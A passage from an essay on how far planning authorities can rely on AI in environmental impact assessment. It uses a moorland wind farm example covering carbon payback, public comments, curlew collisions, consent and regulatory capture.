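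Weighing a wind farm's carbon savings against grazing is partly a factual question. Thirty 4-megawatt turbines running at an average of 30 per cent of capacity produce about 315,000 megawatt-hours a year. If each megawatt-hour replaces electricity that would have emitted 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the wind farm avoids 126,000 tonnes a year. If the grid has become cleaner and the figure is 0.1 tonnes, it avoids about 32,000. If construction and drained peat release 150,000 tonnes, the wind farm makes up for this in 1.2 years in the first case and 4.8 in the second. Software can do these calculations, but an energy specialist should justify the assumption about the grid.

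The other part is how much grazing to give up for the carbon saving, and the weighting example showed that the choice of weights can reverse a ranking. The graziers also hold legal rights, so they are more than one interest among many. In England, for example, building on common land usually requires a separate consent under the Commons Act 2006. Even if the carbon saving outweighs the lost grazing in a model, the company still has to negotiate with the graziers or follow whatever legal procedure allows the state to override them.

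**Comments.** AI can group the 901 letters, but sample checks are a poor safeguard because a random sample of 50 would include the farmer's warning about the ditch less than 6 per cent of the time. Once a program has removed the standard text, the officer can read the rest herself and easily detect errors in the summary. Thousands of individually written letters would take several officers to read, but the authority should pay for them before it relies on a summary that nobody can check. *Principles for use of AI in IA* (Bingham, Bond and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that the authority tell people beforehand that AI may analyse their comments and let them withdraw.

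**Significance.** The council has to decide for itself whether an effect is significant, but the work behind that decision differs from effect to effect. The law sets a limit for noise, so an acoustician can check the AI's comparison with it. For the curlews, the authority's ecologist should record her view of the risk before she reads the AI's, and the council should apply the limit set through the participatory process. Bingham and colleagues list ambiguous criteria for judging significance among the limitations of AI. The chapel has no such limit, and only a process in which the villagers explain what the place means to them can supply a standard. If the chapel were sacred to an Indigenous people with a right to be asked for consent, even a fair finding that the effect was minor could not replace their answer.

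**Approval.** The law gives this decision to the council. AI can help once the councillors have written down their reasons. Schramm describes using recent models to look for contradictions between sections and for conclusions without evidence. If a draft decision assumes four dead curlews in one paragraph and two in another, the councillors should learn of the contradiction before the company's lawyers do, and then decide for themselves how to resolve it.

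### What better models would change

Some reasons for relying on people grow weaker as models improve. If software predicted collisions at operating wind farms more accurately than ornithologists did, the council would have good reason to start from the software's estimate. Wider coverage has a similar effect, since a model that surveyors have tested on nearby moors needs fewer checks on this one. But releasing a new model doesn't widen coverage by itself, because people still have to dig holes in the peat and talk to the villagers.

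Authority, consent and accountability do not depend on how accurate a model is. Even if a model correctly predicted how every councillor would vote and why, a company would have no permission until the council voted. A better model also does not necessarily represent the public more closely. The newest models that Alexander and Kling tested gave consistent values for clean water, but these were still far from the public's.

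A legislature can give software the authority to decide, as Australia's has done for some government decisions. Accuracy is a fair argument for doing so when applying a noise limit, because the public has already settled what is acceptable, but a poor one when deciding about a sacred site, where people disagree about what matters and who may decide. In either case, the change should come from an open vote. If an authority gradually stops reading what its software produces, the software ends up deciding without anyone having agreed to it.

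A more accurate tool requires a more accurate reviewer, so an authority that buys a better tool should reconsider how it divides the work between the two. For the collision estimate, experts could eventually move from forming their own judgment first to considering the AI's advice from the start, and perhaps to checking only a sample of its estimates.

Shared monitoring might bring that about sooner than a better model. If twenty similar wind farms pooled one year of carcass searches, searchers would expect to find about 20 curlews in total if four died at each site and 10 if two did. A cut-off of 15 would give the wrong answer only about one time in ten, compared with one in four after five years at a single site. The authority could have ornithologists and software record separate predictions for each new wind farm, then compare both with the pooled results. Pérez-Ortiz would treat every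 AI system in use as provisional and set in advance the conditions for withdrawing it, which would also let the authority reverse the move if the software's predictions got worse.

### If facts and values cannot be separated

Funtowicz and Ravetz would object that the test relies on a distinction nobody can draw cleanly. Pérez-Ortiz's own account of wicked problems supports this objection, because in it the choice of explanation is a value judgment that determines what counts as a solution. Suppose curlews on the moor have been declining for ten years. Foxes take the eggs, drained ground offers chicks less food, and dogs disturb the nests. If the company's report attributes the decline to foxes, the obvious remedy is to control them and build the turbines, but if it attributes the decline to drainage, the access road looks much worse. All three explanations may be partly true, so a consultant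 can favour one without writing anything false.

The test works despite some overlap, because it depends on whether people still disagree when they accept the same facts. An authority can ask each side what evidence would change its mind. If the company and the villagers would both accept the result of a dye test on the north ditch, they can leave the question to a hydrologist. If no result would change either side's position, they probably disagree about something other than the water.

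Trying more than one reasonable value choice also helps show which decisions need public discussion. If lowering the peat cut-off from 40 to 20 per cent leaves every turbine where it is, the authority can leave the cut-off to the mapmaker. If it puts two more turbines on land mapped as peat, people need to discuss those two turbines but not the rest of the map. Without this check, almost every technical choice would qualify for a public meeting, and most people would not attend that many.

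Deciding which questions are technical is itself a governance-sensitive question. A consultant who works for the company could label the acceptable number of dead birds a technical matter and keep it out of public view. The authority should therefore publish a list of the decisions and the arrangements for each during scoping, and let anyone object to it. This won't work where scoping doesn't happen. IAIA's *Session Chair Reports* (2025) say that projects funded by the World Bank and other development institutions often skip scoping in some African countries whose laws require it. Publishing the list also won't reveal an assumption that everyone shares, so it only partly solves the problem.

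### If people decide slowly or serve the powerful

Reserving decisions for people can also cause delay and protect bad decisions. On the figures above, each year of delay to the wind farm results in 32,000 to 126,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions that the turbines would have avoided. According to IAIA's session reports, regulators often grant approvals without adequately considering the technical concerns raised during the assessment. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed how much a conflict of interest can distort even measurements.

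The test gives AI much of the slow work, including mapping, calculation and sorting. It also allows for deadlines. If the residents have not agreed on a limit for bird deaths after three months, the council can set one and explain its choice. But where a decision requires consent, silence after a deadline does not count as permission. Some of the specialists Bond and Dusík surveyed feared that people would use AI to generate statements that slow agencies down. Grouping these statements by claim would limit the delay and still let agencies consider any new evidence.

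Regulatory capture is a harder problem, because software does not remove it if the captured authority chooses the model, the data and the instructions. An independent body could help guard against this by running the software with published instructions and releasing the estimates before the council votes. If the council then approved the wind farm despite a prediction that the spring would fail, it would have to explain publicly why it disagreed.

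Reserving a decision for people would be of little use where nobody can challenge a council or vote it out, because the decision would stay with those who already control the process. Residents there might well get a better result from a fairly designed AI model. But preventing the same people from controlling the model would take independent courts or regulators, which such a place lacks.
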